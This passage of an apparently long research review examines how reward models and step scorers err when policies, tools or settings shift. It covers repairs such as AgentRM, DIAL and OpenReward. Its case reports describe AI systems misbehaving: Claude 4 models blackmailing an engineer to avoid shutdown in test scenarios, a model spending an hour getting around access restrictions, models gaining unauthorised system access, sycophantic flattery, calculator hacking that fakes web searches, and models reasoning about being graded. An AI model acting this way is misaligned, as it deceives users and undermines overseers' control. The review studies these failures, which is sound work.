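More completions from the old policy could remove the 0.1 but not the 0.3, because they would only bring the score closer to 0.7, the correct value for the old policy. This resembles absorbed dynamics, except that the score has absorbed the behaviour of the old policy instead of the old tool. It can happen even when the training data is unambiguous, since enough completions would determine q1 exactly.

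The mismatch is harmful when a developer uses the score to decide how many attempts to make. Park and colleagues calculate the number needed for a probability C of at least one success as log(1 − C) / log(1 − p), rounded up, where p is the chance of success per attempt. For a 99% chance, the formula gives 3 attempts if p is the score of 0.8, but 10 if p is the true rate of 0.4. Making only three attempts would produce at least one success just 78% of the time. In their tests on MATH500, the uncorrected Qwen scores led to about one attempt per problem, so the gains from repeated sampling almost vanished.

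A mismatch can also change the ranking of steps. Suppose the old policy succeeds 70% of the time after calling a flight-search tool and 60% of the time after opening the airline's website. The new policy is poor at reading the tool's tables, so it succeeds 40% of the time after calling the tool and 55% of the time after opening the website. Even a perfect estimate of q1 would then rank the tool call first, which is the wrong step for the new policy.

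To illustrate learning error, Qiao and colleagues compared scores with labels from the same source as the training labels. The errors centred on zero for problems like those in training and were much larger for geometry problems left out of training. They then had a weaker model, with 2 billion parameters, complete each partial solution 16 times. Judged by these completions, the scores were too high on familiar problems and even higher on unfamiliar ones.

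These results are consistent with the two-part explanation but don't measure either part separately. The evidence is histograms without summary figures, and the second comparison measures the total error, r − q2. On the unfamiliar problems, some of that total is probably learning error. Measuring the mismatch alone would require both policies to complete the same partial solutions.

The proposed correction combines the scores of 20 scoring heads in two steps. To reduce learning error, a small network learns from held-out labels which heads to trust on a given partial solution. To counter the mismatch, the second step shifts weight towards the heads with lower scores. On four benchmarks, the full method lowered the average calibration error from 0.257 to 0.186. On the one benchmark where Qiao and colleagues report calibration without each step, leaving out either step made calibration worse.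 These gains don't show how much of the error comes from each source, because lowering a score that is too high helps whether the excess comes from poor learning or from a change of policy.

### Adding a changed tool

A success rate depends on the tools as well as the policy, so changing a tool adds a third term to the score's error. In the example, if a less reliable booking tool reduces the new policy's chance of success from 0.4 to 0.1, the score of 0.8 is too high by 0.7. Of that, 0.1 comes from learning error, 0.3 from the new policy and 0.3 from the new tool.

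How much of the change in a step's score is attributed to the policy and how much to the tool depends on which is changed first. The old policy may be good at recovering from errors and still succeed 60% of the time with the new tool. In that case, if the tool is changed first, it accounts for only 0.1 and the policy for 0.5.

| | Old tool | New tool |
|---|---|---|
| Old policy | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| New policy | 0.4 | 0.1 |

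All four success rates are needed to describe the problem, because a developer who knew only the first and last could not tell whether to repair the tool, train the policy to recover from errors, or collect new labels for the scorer.

None of the studies cited here keeps an agent's policy fixed and changes only its environment. Qiao and colleagues vary the policy and the problems, but their solutions don't use tools that could change. Park and colleagues also study mathematics and leave agents to future work. AgentProcessBench has expert labels for real tool calls, but only in recorded runs. The claim that a changed tool makes step scores wrong therefore rests on the mathematics and on worked examples, and how often this happens in practice is unknown.

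The missing experiment would be simple. Experimenters could save an agent's record just before a tool call, then have the same agent continue many times with the original tool and many times with a version that fails more often. If the tool's description stays the same, the scorer's input before the call is identical in both conditions, so the scorer can't avoid error if the success rates differ. Scores after the tool responds are a separate test. They should fall after an error message if the scorer has learned what such messages mean, but may not if it was never trained on them.

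### Which errors do more damage

Errors in the two directions don't have equal effects. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, prove this for best-of-n selection with a scorer that only accepts or rejects. Let p be the share of correct answers among the policy's attempts and α the share of wrong answers that the scorer accepts. If it accepts every correct answer, then as the number of attempts grows, the chance of selecting a correct one approaches

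p / (p + (1 − p)α)

False acceptances limit how often selection can succeed, however many attempts the policy makes. If 20% of attempts are correct and the scorer accepts every correct answer and half of the wrong ones, the selected answer is correct at most one time in three. More attempts can make up for false rejections. If the scorer instead rejects half of the correct answers but never accepts a wrong one, selection succeeds 81% of the time with 16 attempts and 99.9% with 64.

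That contrast holds only when the scorer makes one kind of error. If a scorer that accepts half of the wrong answers also rejects half of the correct ones, the limit falls from one in three to one in five, no better than choosing at random. False rejections can therefore lower the limit when the scorer also accepts wrong answers. The proof also covers only selection, not reinforcement learning.

On PRMBench, a test of errors in reasoning steps, the Qwen scorer accepted 95% of correct steps but also 69% of incorrect ones. Agrawal and colleagues attribute this kind of over-acceptance partly to training data. In PRM800K, a widely used set of step labels, 73.1% of the steps are correct, but only 14.2% of the complete solutions are. Their method, PRISM, trains the scorer on pairs of possible next steps that follow the same partial solution. It also creates wrong next steps by presenting a later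 step from the solution too early. Training with PRISM reduced false acceptances to 47%, but false rejections rose from 4% to 13%.

Comparisons between steps that share a history don't determine the overall level of the scores, because adding a constant to every score for that history leaves the comparisons unchanged. Agrawal and colleagues treat this level as irrelevant, which is correct for choosing between two next steps but not for adding scores over steps or applying a fixed threshold. PRISM starts from a scorer that already has a scale, which may limit the problem, but the new pairs do nothing to keep that scale accurate.

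The evidence from reinforcement learning is mixed. When PRISM replaced the original scorer in training, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy's score rose from 31.2% to 42.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 3.6% to 9.6% on problems from the AMC, a mathematics competition, and from 14.2% to 15.8% on MATH500. It fell slightly on two harder sets, from 6.3% to 5.9% and from 5.0% to 4.0%. Only the GSM8K gain is both large and measured on a large test set. PRISM also had extra training data, so the comparison doesn't show that fewer false acceptances caused the improvement.

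If the asymmetry carries over to agents, the direction of a shift matters as much as its size. A weaker policy or a less reliable tool makes old success estimates too high, which leads to false acceptances. A stronger policy or a better tool makes them too low, so a filter with a fixed threshold would discard good runs but let fewer bad ones through.

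## Evidence from production training and released models

AI companies sometimes publish accounts of training rewards that had unintended effects in products people were already using. The training is on a far larger scale than in academic experiments, but most of the evidence is about how the trained model behaved, not the scores it received. This matters because a reward model and the policy trained with it can fail separately.

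If the travel agent starts to confirm bookings that it never paid for, the company could write an honest reply to one of those orders and have the reward model score it alongside the false confirmation. If the false confirmation scores higher, the reward model has failed. It may score chat well but bookings badly, or it may measure the wrong thing everywhere, such as how pleased a reader will be, and the mistake has only now caused harm. If the honest reply scores higher, the reward model has ranked this case correctly and the policy has failed, perhaps because the company never used the reward model on bookings during training. Companies rarely publish such comparisons, so outsiders usually have to infer which failure occurred.

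### The flattering version of GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI later explained the update's problems in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Sycophancy here means a model's tendency to please people at the expense of honesty or their interests.

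OpenAI combines several reward signals in reinforcement learning, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The relative weights of these signals shape the final model. One update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, changed how memory was used and included fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. User feedback probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because it sometimes favours agreeable answers.

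Changing the weights on the reward signals can cause this kind of failure even if no scorer becomes less accurate. Suppose the primary signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while the user-feedback signal gives them 0.5 and 0.9. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the honest answer scores higher, 0.74 to 0.58. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.74 to 0.62. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI's account doesn't give the real weights.

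OpenAI's standard pre-release evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later said this was the wrong decision.

The user trial was a weak check on the new reward because it relied partly on the same kind of evidence as the reward itself. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and how much people used the model. If users' immediate approval is a poor guide to what is good for them, the reward and the trial err in the same direction. Eisenstein and colleagues had a similar problem when they judged an ensemble with a model trained on the same preference pairs.

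Poor generalisation may have contributed. Users had rated earlier, less flattering versions, so any model that predicted those ratings had to extrapolate as the policy became more flattering. But people in the trial saw the flattering version and apparently approved of it, so it is more likely that the signal predicted approval fairly well and approval was the wrong target. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, likewise attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time. A thumbs-up has the same weakness as a label on a single reply, because the user gives it before the consequences are known.

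A change in use may have made the error more harmful. OpenAI observes that people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which was less common a year earlier. The scorer can overrate a poem and a plan to leave a job equally, but excessive praise for the plan could do much more damage.

OpenAI presents its diagnosis as an early assessment and reports no training run that left out the new signal or restored the old weights. It is therefore unknown how much each change contributed.

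### A reward for one personality

A year later, OpenAI found that a single reward had led its models to put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1.

The habit was concentrated in an optional personality called Nerdy, which was instructed to use playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. On average, a Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many mentions as a response without that personality.

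OpenAI then compared reinforcement learning outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither word. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the outputs with these words higher. A prompt-level offset can't explain this, because the outputs answered the same prompts. Creature words had evidently become a shortcut feature for playfulness, although the figure counts datasets and so doesn't show how strong the preference was.

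The Nerdy reward scored only responses given with the Nerdy instructions, so it can't have scored ordinary responses incorrectly. Yet as mentions increased with those instructions, they increased by nearly the same proportion without them. OpenAI concludes that the policy carried the habit over to responses without the instructions.

Reused data may have spread the habit further. OpenAI uses some model outputs as examples for later fine-tuning, and it found many creature words in the examples for GPT-5.5. That model never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. A habit can outlast the reward that produced it, so a developer who inspected only the rewards applied to GPT-5.5's ordinary chats could have missed the source.

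This is the clearest published case, because OpenAI checked the scores as well as the behaviour. The scorer overrated a superficial feature in the Nerdy condition, while the policy failed in other conditions that the scorer never covered. The second claim is somewhat uncertain, because another reward that favoured creatures in every condition would also produce parallel increases. A second run without the Nerdy reward would have tested this. OpenAI both removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, so a later decline would not show which measure worked.

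### Chat training and agent tests

Good behaviour doesn't always spread from a narrow condition to a broad one as easily as the goblins did. Anthropic's November 2025 study of reward hacking in production reinforcement learning examined models that learn to earn rewards by cheating instead of doing the intended task. Safety training on chat-like prompts improved behaviour in chat-like tests, but problems persisted in agent tasks.

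That result comes from testing the policy, and it would look the same whether the reward model had judged agent behaviour badly or had never been given any to judge. Testing the reward model itself on pairs of good and bad agent runs, as the agent benchmarks do, could settle the question.

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigates why Claude 4 models misbehaved in fictional scenarios that tested them as agents, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. At the time, the vast majority of Anthropic's training data for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour was chat without tool use. This had been enough when people used the models mainly for chat.

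The team considered three explanations. The safety training might have accidentally rewarded misconduct, other training might have generalised badly, or the safety training might have left gaps in which the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. They favour the last, partly because misconduct declined during reinforcement learning even in a baseline model. That decline is good evidence against the first explanation but weaker evidence against the second, because the runs used only environments aimed at harmlessness and did not test the effects of training for coding or other skills.

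A further experiment supports the idea of gaps. The team added tool descriptions and more varied background instructions to chat environments containing harmful requests, leaving the users' requests unchanged. The model improved somewhat faster on the agent tests, even though the tools were of no use for the task. Broader contexts therefore helped, but the team changed the tools and instructions together, so their separate effects are unknown.

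But the lack of agent data can't be the whole explanation. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved after fine-tuning on different examples, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Examples added | Misconduct |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Agent scenarios in which the model behaves well | 15% |
| Agent scenarios in which it also reasons about its values | about 3% |
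| A larger set of the same kind | about 1% |
| Chats advising users about ethical dilemmas | about 1% |
| The same kind of chats without a final rewrite of the answers | 19% |

The training chats had no tool use, and the user, rather than the model, faced the dilemma. Training on them still worked as well as training on a set of agent scenarios 28 times as large. Nearly all of the benefit depended on a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of the character and values it wants Claude to have. Chat training can therefore carry over to agents, but how well depends heavily on what the answers contain.

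These experiments trained the policy on examples, without a reward model, but one comparison used Anthropic's preference model, the reward model it uses in training from human feedback. The team built the set that lowered misconduct to 15% by using an LLM judge to discard runs in which the model misbehaved. Choosing runs by the preference model's score instead gave a worse result. Kutasov and colleagues believe the preference model of the time was poorly calibrated about appropriate behaviour in this setting.

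Their account gives no figure for the second filter and no scores for good and bad runs. The judge had an advantage because its instructions specified exactly which misconduct to look for, while a preference model scores general quality. If the team kept every run above a fixed score, prompt-level offsets could also have distorted the selection. The comparison is still the most direct evidence in these accounts that a production scorer did poorly on agents.

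It also complicates the explanation that safety training left gaps. A company that has never applied its reward model to agents could try to close the gap by doing so, but if the reward model misjudges agents, this would reinforce some of the wrong behaviour. Claude 4's failures may have come from a gap in training that Anthropic could not have closed with the reward model it had.

### Failures without an identified reward

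For many failures, published sources don't identify the reward responsible. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes one such failure at OpenAI. Starting with GPT-5.1, some models used the browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if they had searched the web. The paper calls this "calculator hacking" and classes it as reward hacking. It occurred in 11.0 of every 100,000 turns with GPT-5.2 and 35.2 with GPT-5.4.

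A scorer that favoured visible tool use could teach such a habit, and scorers on Plan-RewardBench did show that preference. But a reward for correct answers that ignored how the model reached them could teach it too, and the cause can't be identified from the rate of misbehaviour. An LLM judge measured the rates, so they also depend on how well it recognises the behaviour.

The same work shows that a policy's behaviour can depend on small differences in its environment. Before examining GPT-5.4's production results, the team tried to predict them by having the model continue conversations from GPT-5.2's users. This gave an estimate of 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 turns, about a twentieth of the actual rate. To find out why, they had GPT-5.4 continue conversations from its own users in the same test environment. The largest errors came mainly from differences between the test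 environment and the real product, and much less from changes in what users asked. In a perfectly matched environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main difference was in the software that generated the responses. The comparison did not involve a reward model, so a gap between testing and use is weak evidence that a reward model generalised badly.

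A policy's limited ability can also look like a flawed reward model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work alone for very long periods. It was once told to post its results only to Slack, but the benchmark it was working on asked for them to be posted publicly on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a way around its access restrictions and posted them there. OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured such failures. The company found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training this ability kept the model's behaviour acceptable for longer. Forgetting would not explain the hour spent getting around the restrictions, but it could explain some violations that a perfectly accurate reward model would have penalised.

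A policy may also behave differently because it has learned about grading. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that o3 and newer models reasoned more about how a task is rewarded, graded or supervised as capabilities training progressed. A model that reasons this way could behave well when it expects to be graded and worse when it doesn't, even if the scorer is accurate in every case it scores.

### What companies can and do disclose

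Even a developer with full access to the training records may not find the cause of a model's behaviour. In 2026, Anthropic investigated incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. The checks before release had given no warning of misconduct this severe. One model had explained away strong evidence that it was on the real internet. Anthropic searched its training data and earlier models but found no single root cause for this biased reasoning. Examples appeared in reinforcement learning but did not become more frequent as training progressed, which suggests that the environments didn't directly reward them.

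Such investigations lack a control group. To measure what one reward contributed, a company would have to repeat the training without that reward and keep everything else the same, which is expensive for a large model. Developers also change many things at once. OpenAI mentions five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, often with many small adjustments to training, but explains the reward signals only for the update it withdrew.

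The published cases are also unrepresentative. Their failures were easy to notice, because users complained about the models' tone and OpenAI could count the word "goblin". A reward that made travel advice slightly less accurate would be harder to notice, and a company has little reason to write a post-mortem about a reward model that worked well in a new setting. The accounts show that these failures occur in released products, but not what share of reward models fail when their setting changes.

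## What attempted repairs reveal about the causes

When a repair removes an error, that is evidence about what caused the error, but it is often weak because one repair can change several things. For example, extra training data from agent tasks might stop the reward model from relying on a shortcut, constrain its scores on inputs that earlier training left unconstrained, or simply teach it to read tool calls. The more informative studies include a control that leaves out part of the repair.

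### More data from agent tasks

Training on tool-call pairs made scorers better at judging tool calls, but this doesn't show whether they also improve on tasks absent from the training data. To find out, *AgentRM* (Xia, Fan and colleagues, 2025) trained a scorer with 8 billion parameters in a simulated online shop, household and science laboratory. An agent explored each environment, then finished the task several times from the points it had reached. The scorer learned to predict the average result from each point. Its scores, like the step scores for mathematics, therefore estimate how well one particular policy would do from a given point.

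The team then had a Llama model of the same size, without any agent training, attempt tasks in nine environments, six of them new to the scorer. Choosing the best of five runs by score gave an average result of 61.5 out of 100, compared with 52.7 for a single run, a gain of 8.8 points. With every environment weighted equally, the gain was 7.6 points in the three training environments and 9.7 in the new ones. The largest gain came from a maze game that seems to have only 25 test cases, and without it the gain in new environments was 6.0. In one new environment, a set of planning games, selection lowered the result from 37.7 to 33.3.

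Choosing among five runs could beat a single run regardless of what the scorer had learned, so the team also had the untrained Llama model choose among the five. Its choices averaged 52.1, no better than a single run, so the training mattered. A scorer trained on only 4,000 states reached 57.6, more than half the way from 52.1 to 61.5.

A few labels could have a large effect where earlier training had left the scores unconstrained, but labels from a shopping task can't directly constrain scores in a maze task. The scorer probably learned something that agent tasks have in common, such as how to recognise an action that makes no progress. Its scoring does not seem to have improved in general, because using it to select solutions to school mathematics problems lowered accuracy from 81.1% to 79.1%. Training a second scorer on the same number of chat labels would have helped to show whether the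 effect came from familiarity with agent runs or from practice at scoring.

Two further results suggest limits to this repair. On questions that an agent answers by querying databases, selection raised the result for Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, but it lowered the result for a Qwen model from 80.0 to 48.3. The task was the same, so the scorer may have misjudged runs from an unfamiliar policy. (The comparison also sets random samples against the model's most probable output, but that seems unlikely to explain a loss of 32 points.)

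The other result, on absorbed dynamics, came from removing the environment's replies from the scorer's input. The average barely changed, from 61.5 to 61.2. Removing the agent's written reasoning as well lowered it to 58.3, so the reasoning may have repeated what the replies contained. Xia and colleagues suggest that the scorer may infer the consequences of actions by itself. That works while the tools behave as usual, but such a scorer could keep rewarding searches after the search tool has stopped returning results.

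The form of the labels may have helped too. Scores trained on results have no arbitrary offset between histories, so they can be compared across histories. Xia and colleagues used this comparability in a second method, which repeatedly scores up to 25 partial runs and continues from the best five. This method raised the average to 63.3, but without a pairwise scorer trained on the same runs, it is unclear how much the comparable scores contributed.

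### Unlabelled text from the new domain

A repair that uses no new labels is easier to interpret, because it adds no direct evidence about which answers people prefer in the new domain. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) proposes such a method, called DIAL. It trains a reward model on labelled pairs from a source domain, while a second part of the network measures the distance between the model's representations of source texts and of unlabelled texts from the target domain. Training reduces this distance so that the part that calculates the score receives similar representations from both domains.

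The table compares DIAL with a model trained only on the source pairs and one trained on labelled target data. All three are based on a 2-billion-parameter language model. The last row gives rank correlations with human grades instead of accuracies.

| Source and target | Source labels only | DIAL | Target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| English answers; Korean, Thai and Chinese translations | 62.1% | 66.1% | 65.9% |
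| Formal text; noisy internet text | 67.1% | 70.3% | 72.7% |
| Ten labelled examples; the full dataset | 84.5% | 92.0% | 100% |
| Fragments of student essays; whole essays | 0.508 | 0.556 | 0.855 |

On translated answers, DIAL did as well as training on target labels. The English pairs must therefore have contained most of the necessary information, which the ordinary reward model failed to apply in other languages. This is good evidence of imperfect learning. On essays, however, DIAL closed only about a seventh of the gap, and a simpler method that used no target text did slightly better, at 0.562. A whole essay has qualities that a fragment lacks, such as the order of its arguments, so labels on fragments may not contain the information needed to grade it. Moving from chat answers to complete agent runs seems more like moving from fragments to essays than like translation.

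The English labels alone don't determine the Korean scores, so DIAL assumes that good and bad answers are arranged similarly in both domains. Wu and Choudhury tested this with a toy task in which the model had to find the odd one out among five foods. If every source example contained four fruits and one other food, an ordinary reward model could learn the rule "not a fruit". Ordinary models often did no better than chance on other food groups, while DIAL generalised.

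A network can take a shortcut when aligning its representations of the source and target tasks. If the source task is to find a vegetable among fruits and the target task is to find a fruit among vegetables, the network can learn to represent fruits and vegetables similarly without learning what makes an item the odd one out.

DIAL can also adapt a reward model during reinforcement learning, using the policy's latest answers as the unlabelled target text. In a test of whether to comply with requests that might be harmful, this made the policy improve faster. But it is riskier here to assume that the mixture of good and bad answers stays the same. If the policy has learned a trick and nearly all its answers are now bad, DIAL would still align them with the old mixture, so some could receive high scores.

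### Keeping irrelevant features out of the score

Developers can also try to remove shortcut features from the score itself. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) divide a reward model's internal representation of an answer into two parts. The score depends only on the first, which they call causal. They train a second scoring head to predict people's choices from the other part, and train the representation to make that head fail. Other terms in the training objective limit how much information each part holds and require the two together to preserve the original representation.

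This factored model ranked 62.3% of pairs correctly on dialogue datasets not used in training, compared with 59.7% for a standard reward model. On unfamiliar mathematics problems, it ranked 85.6% correctly, compared with 83.0%. Both gains were 2.6 points. On familiar data, the gains were 1.7 points for dialogue and 2.2 for mathematics, so most of the benefit doesn't seem specific to distribution shift.

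The team also planted a shortcut in the training data by putting the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" before 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones. In the test data, the phrase was equally common in both. The shortcut lowered the standard model's accuracy on familiar dialogue by 11.4 points and the factored model's by 1.7.

The standard model had learned from its data, though. The phrase appears only in the preferred answer in 64% of the training pairs (0.8 × 0.8) and only in the rejected answer in 4% (0.2 × 0.2). When only one answer has the phrase, having it multiplies that answer's odds of being preferred by 16, so the best possible predictor of the training choices would use the phrase. More pairs of this kind would reinforce the error. The experiment therefore shows that the factored model resists misleading data, not that it learns better from good data.

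It is also unclear why the factored model resists the phrase. The second head penalises anything in the irrelevant part that predicts people's choices. The phrase predicts them well, so the penalty should push it out of the irrelevant part, where it belongs. The limit on the causal part could keep the phrase from moving into that part. However, removing the limit lowered accuracy by only 0.5 points on familiar dialogue, though by 4.1 points on unfamiliar dialogue.

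Edits that should change the score give clearer evidence. The team replaced only the final answer in solutions to math problems. When this made a correct answer wrong, the factored model lowered its score in 86.1% of cases, compared with 65.0% for the standard model. The factored model's stability evidently did not come from ignoring the content.

Yang and colleagues also prove that a learned representation can recover the relevant features, up to a reversible recoding. The theorem needs several assumptions:

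- The original representation mixes relevant and irrelevant features in a way that can be undone exactly.
- Different environments change only the irrelevant features, and the reward depends on the relevant ones in the same way everywhere.
- The environments vary so much that any event involving an irrelevant feature is more common in one of them than in another.
- The learned representation has the same distribution in every environment.
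- The learned representation is sufficient to predict the reward, and the true relevant features include nothing superfluous.

If the learned representation depended on an irrelevant feature such as length, the third assumption would make some of the representation's values more common in one environment than in another. The fourth assumption rules this out, so the representation can depend only on relevant features. The fifth ensures that it keeps all of them.

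The third assumption is very demanding. Suppose answer lengths are spread evenly from 0 to 100 words in one dataset and from 0 to 200 in another. In both, half of the answers have either fewer than 50 words or between 100 and 150. A representation could record whether an answer falls in one of these ranges and still have the same distribution in both datasets, so two datasets aren't enough to rule out all information about length.

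The theorem doesn't explain the experimental results, because the team trained each reward model on a single preference dataset and no term in the training objective compares environments. The second assumption is also doubtful for agents. If an airline starts charging for holds, the change affects a relevant feature, what the user pays. Even if every assumption is true, the theorem recovers only the features, not the score calculated from them, so the score could still depend on the old dynamics.

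### Looking up evidence before scoring

Some errors occur because the reward model can't check whether an answer is true. Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *OPENREWARD*, built a reward model that can search Wikipedia, scientific papers and medical literature before it chooses between two long answers. They trained it on 27,000 pairs of answers. For each pair, a language model answered the same question with and without a source document, and the team labelled the answer written with the document as better.

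The table shows accuracy on 2,000 new pairs made in the same way. Chance is 50%. RM-R1 is a judge that reasons in writing but cannot search, and it has the same 7-billion-parameter base model as OpenReward.

| Judge | Wikipedia | Science | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 75.0% | 46.0% | 33.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 with search | 77.0% | 48.0% | 34.0% |
| GPT-4o | 70.0% | 48.2% | 44.0% |
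| GPT-4o with search | 76.4% | 58.6% | 53.4% |
| RM-R1 | 55.4% | 54.8% | 52.3% |
| RM-R1 after training on the 27,000 pairs | 66.0% | 73.0% | 65.0% |
| OpenReward | 93.0% | 90.0% | 91.0% |

Extra training on the pairs, without search, raised RM-R1's average from 54.2% to 68.0%, so the data alone added about 14 points. OpenReward, which also used search, reached 91.3%, so searching added perhaps another 23. Some of that gain may come from other differences in training, since OpenReward's training also rewarded choosing the right search tool. Access to evidence was not enough by itself, because search added less than 2 points to DeepSeek's average and about 9 to GPT-4o's.

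Limited knowledge can't explain all the errors. A judge that knew no medicine would be right about half the time, but DeepSeek was right on only 33% of the medical pairs. It may have preferred the answers written without a document for some quality such as a smoother style, or it may have failed to return usable verdicts. Some labels may also be wrong, because the team assigned them automatically and a document doesn't always improve an answer.

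The way the team made the test pairs may favour OpenReward. A judge trained on such pairs can learn to recognise answers that draw on a document, which might explain some of RM-R1's improvement without search. OpenReward's searches may also find the document that the better answer draws on. On two benchmarks from other sources, OpenReward averaged 78.5%, only slightly more than a judge without search, which averaged 78.1% but had about 15 times as much training data.

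OpenReward's training shows how easily a reward for using tools goes wrong. In the final version, the judge earns credit for a search only if its verdict is correct. When Hu and colleagues gave credit for searches regardless of the verdict, the judge searched far too much. When they gave no credit for searches, it avoided them and guessed.

A scorer for the travel agent could look up the payment record in the same way, but the record would not show how much credit a clarifying question deserves or whether scores from different conversations are comparable.

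### Teaching in several environments

More evidence about individual answers doesn't resolve the ambiguities that appear when an agent moves to a new environment. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies rewards that are weighted sums of known features. It proves that even unlimited feedback in one environment leaves some weights undetermined if another environment allows differences between runs that the first does not.

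Suppose the true reward for a trip is the money saved minus 2 for every change of airport. If a company collects all its feedback in cities with one airport, no trip in the data includes a change. A reward that instead adds 5 for every change gives each of those trips the same total as the true reward. More feedback from those cities can't reveal the mistake, but a few comparisons from a city with two airports can.

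Larian and colleagues' method first selects environments that together expose as many constraints on the reward as possible, then selects feedback within them. They tested it on 50 small grid worlds and 50 layouts of a game in which an agent must avoid lava, holding out ten of each. Agents trained on the selected feedback performed optimally in the held-out grid worlds and almost optimally in the held-out lava layouts. The same amount of randomly selected feedback led to clearly worse decisions. In the lava game, two randomly chosen runs seldom differed in how much lava they touched, so most comparisons gave no evidence about lava contact, the most important feature.

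This supports the idea of an unconstrained region, but the random feedback also came from several environments. For demonstrations in the grid worlds, it covered slightly more environments on average (5.2 compared with 4.3). The experiment therefore shows the value of choosing informative situations, while the argument against relying on a single environment comes from the theorem. The method also needs a teacher who already knows the true reward, and a company that had such a teacher for its travel agent would have little need for a reward model.

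### Planning for every reward the data allow

If no further feedback is available, a developer can look for a decision that is acceptable under every reward that fits the data. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) propose choosing the option x that minimises the worst possible loss:

minimise over x: the maximum of L(r, x) over all rewards r that fit the feedback

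The loss L depends on the intended use, such as planning in an environment with new dynamics. The algorithm handles a simpler use, estimating how much better one given policy is than another. Let M be the largest difference in expected return between the two policies under any reward that fits, and m the smallest. The safest estimate is the midpoint, (M + m)/2, and its error is at most (M − m)/2.

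In one example, a simulated road has 12 states, three unknown reward values and six pieces of feedback. The true difference between the two policies being compared is 0.39. The rewards that fit the feedback give differences from −0.62 to 1.02, so the midpoint estimate is 0.20, with an error of at most 0.82. A developer who picked one of these rewards arbitrarily could be wrong by as much as 1.64.

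The range includes zero, so the feedback doesn't determine which policy is better. The method shows that the developer needs more feedback before relying on the reward, though it hasn't repaired the reward here. An ordinary reward model would return a single number for each policy, with no indication that the feedback was insufficient.

Neither work tests its method on a language model, and both methods would be hard to apply to one. On the simulated road, Lazzati and Metelli can search all the rewards that fit because each consists of three numbers, but such a search is impossible for a network with billions of parameters. A developer could instead train several reward models and use the range of their scores, but the models can share an error, and the true reward may then lie outside that range.
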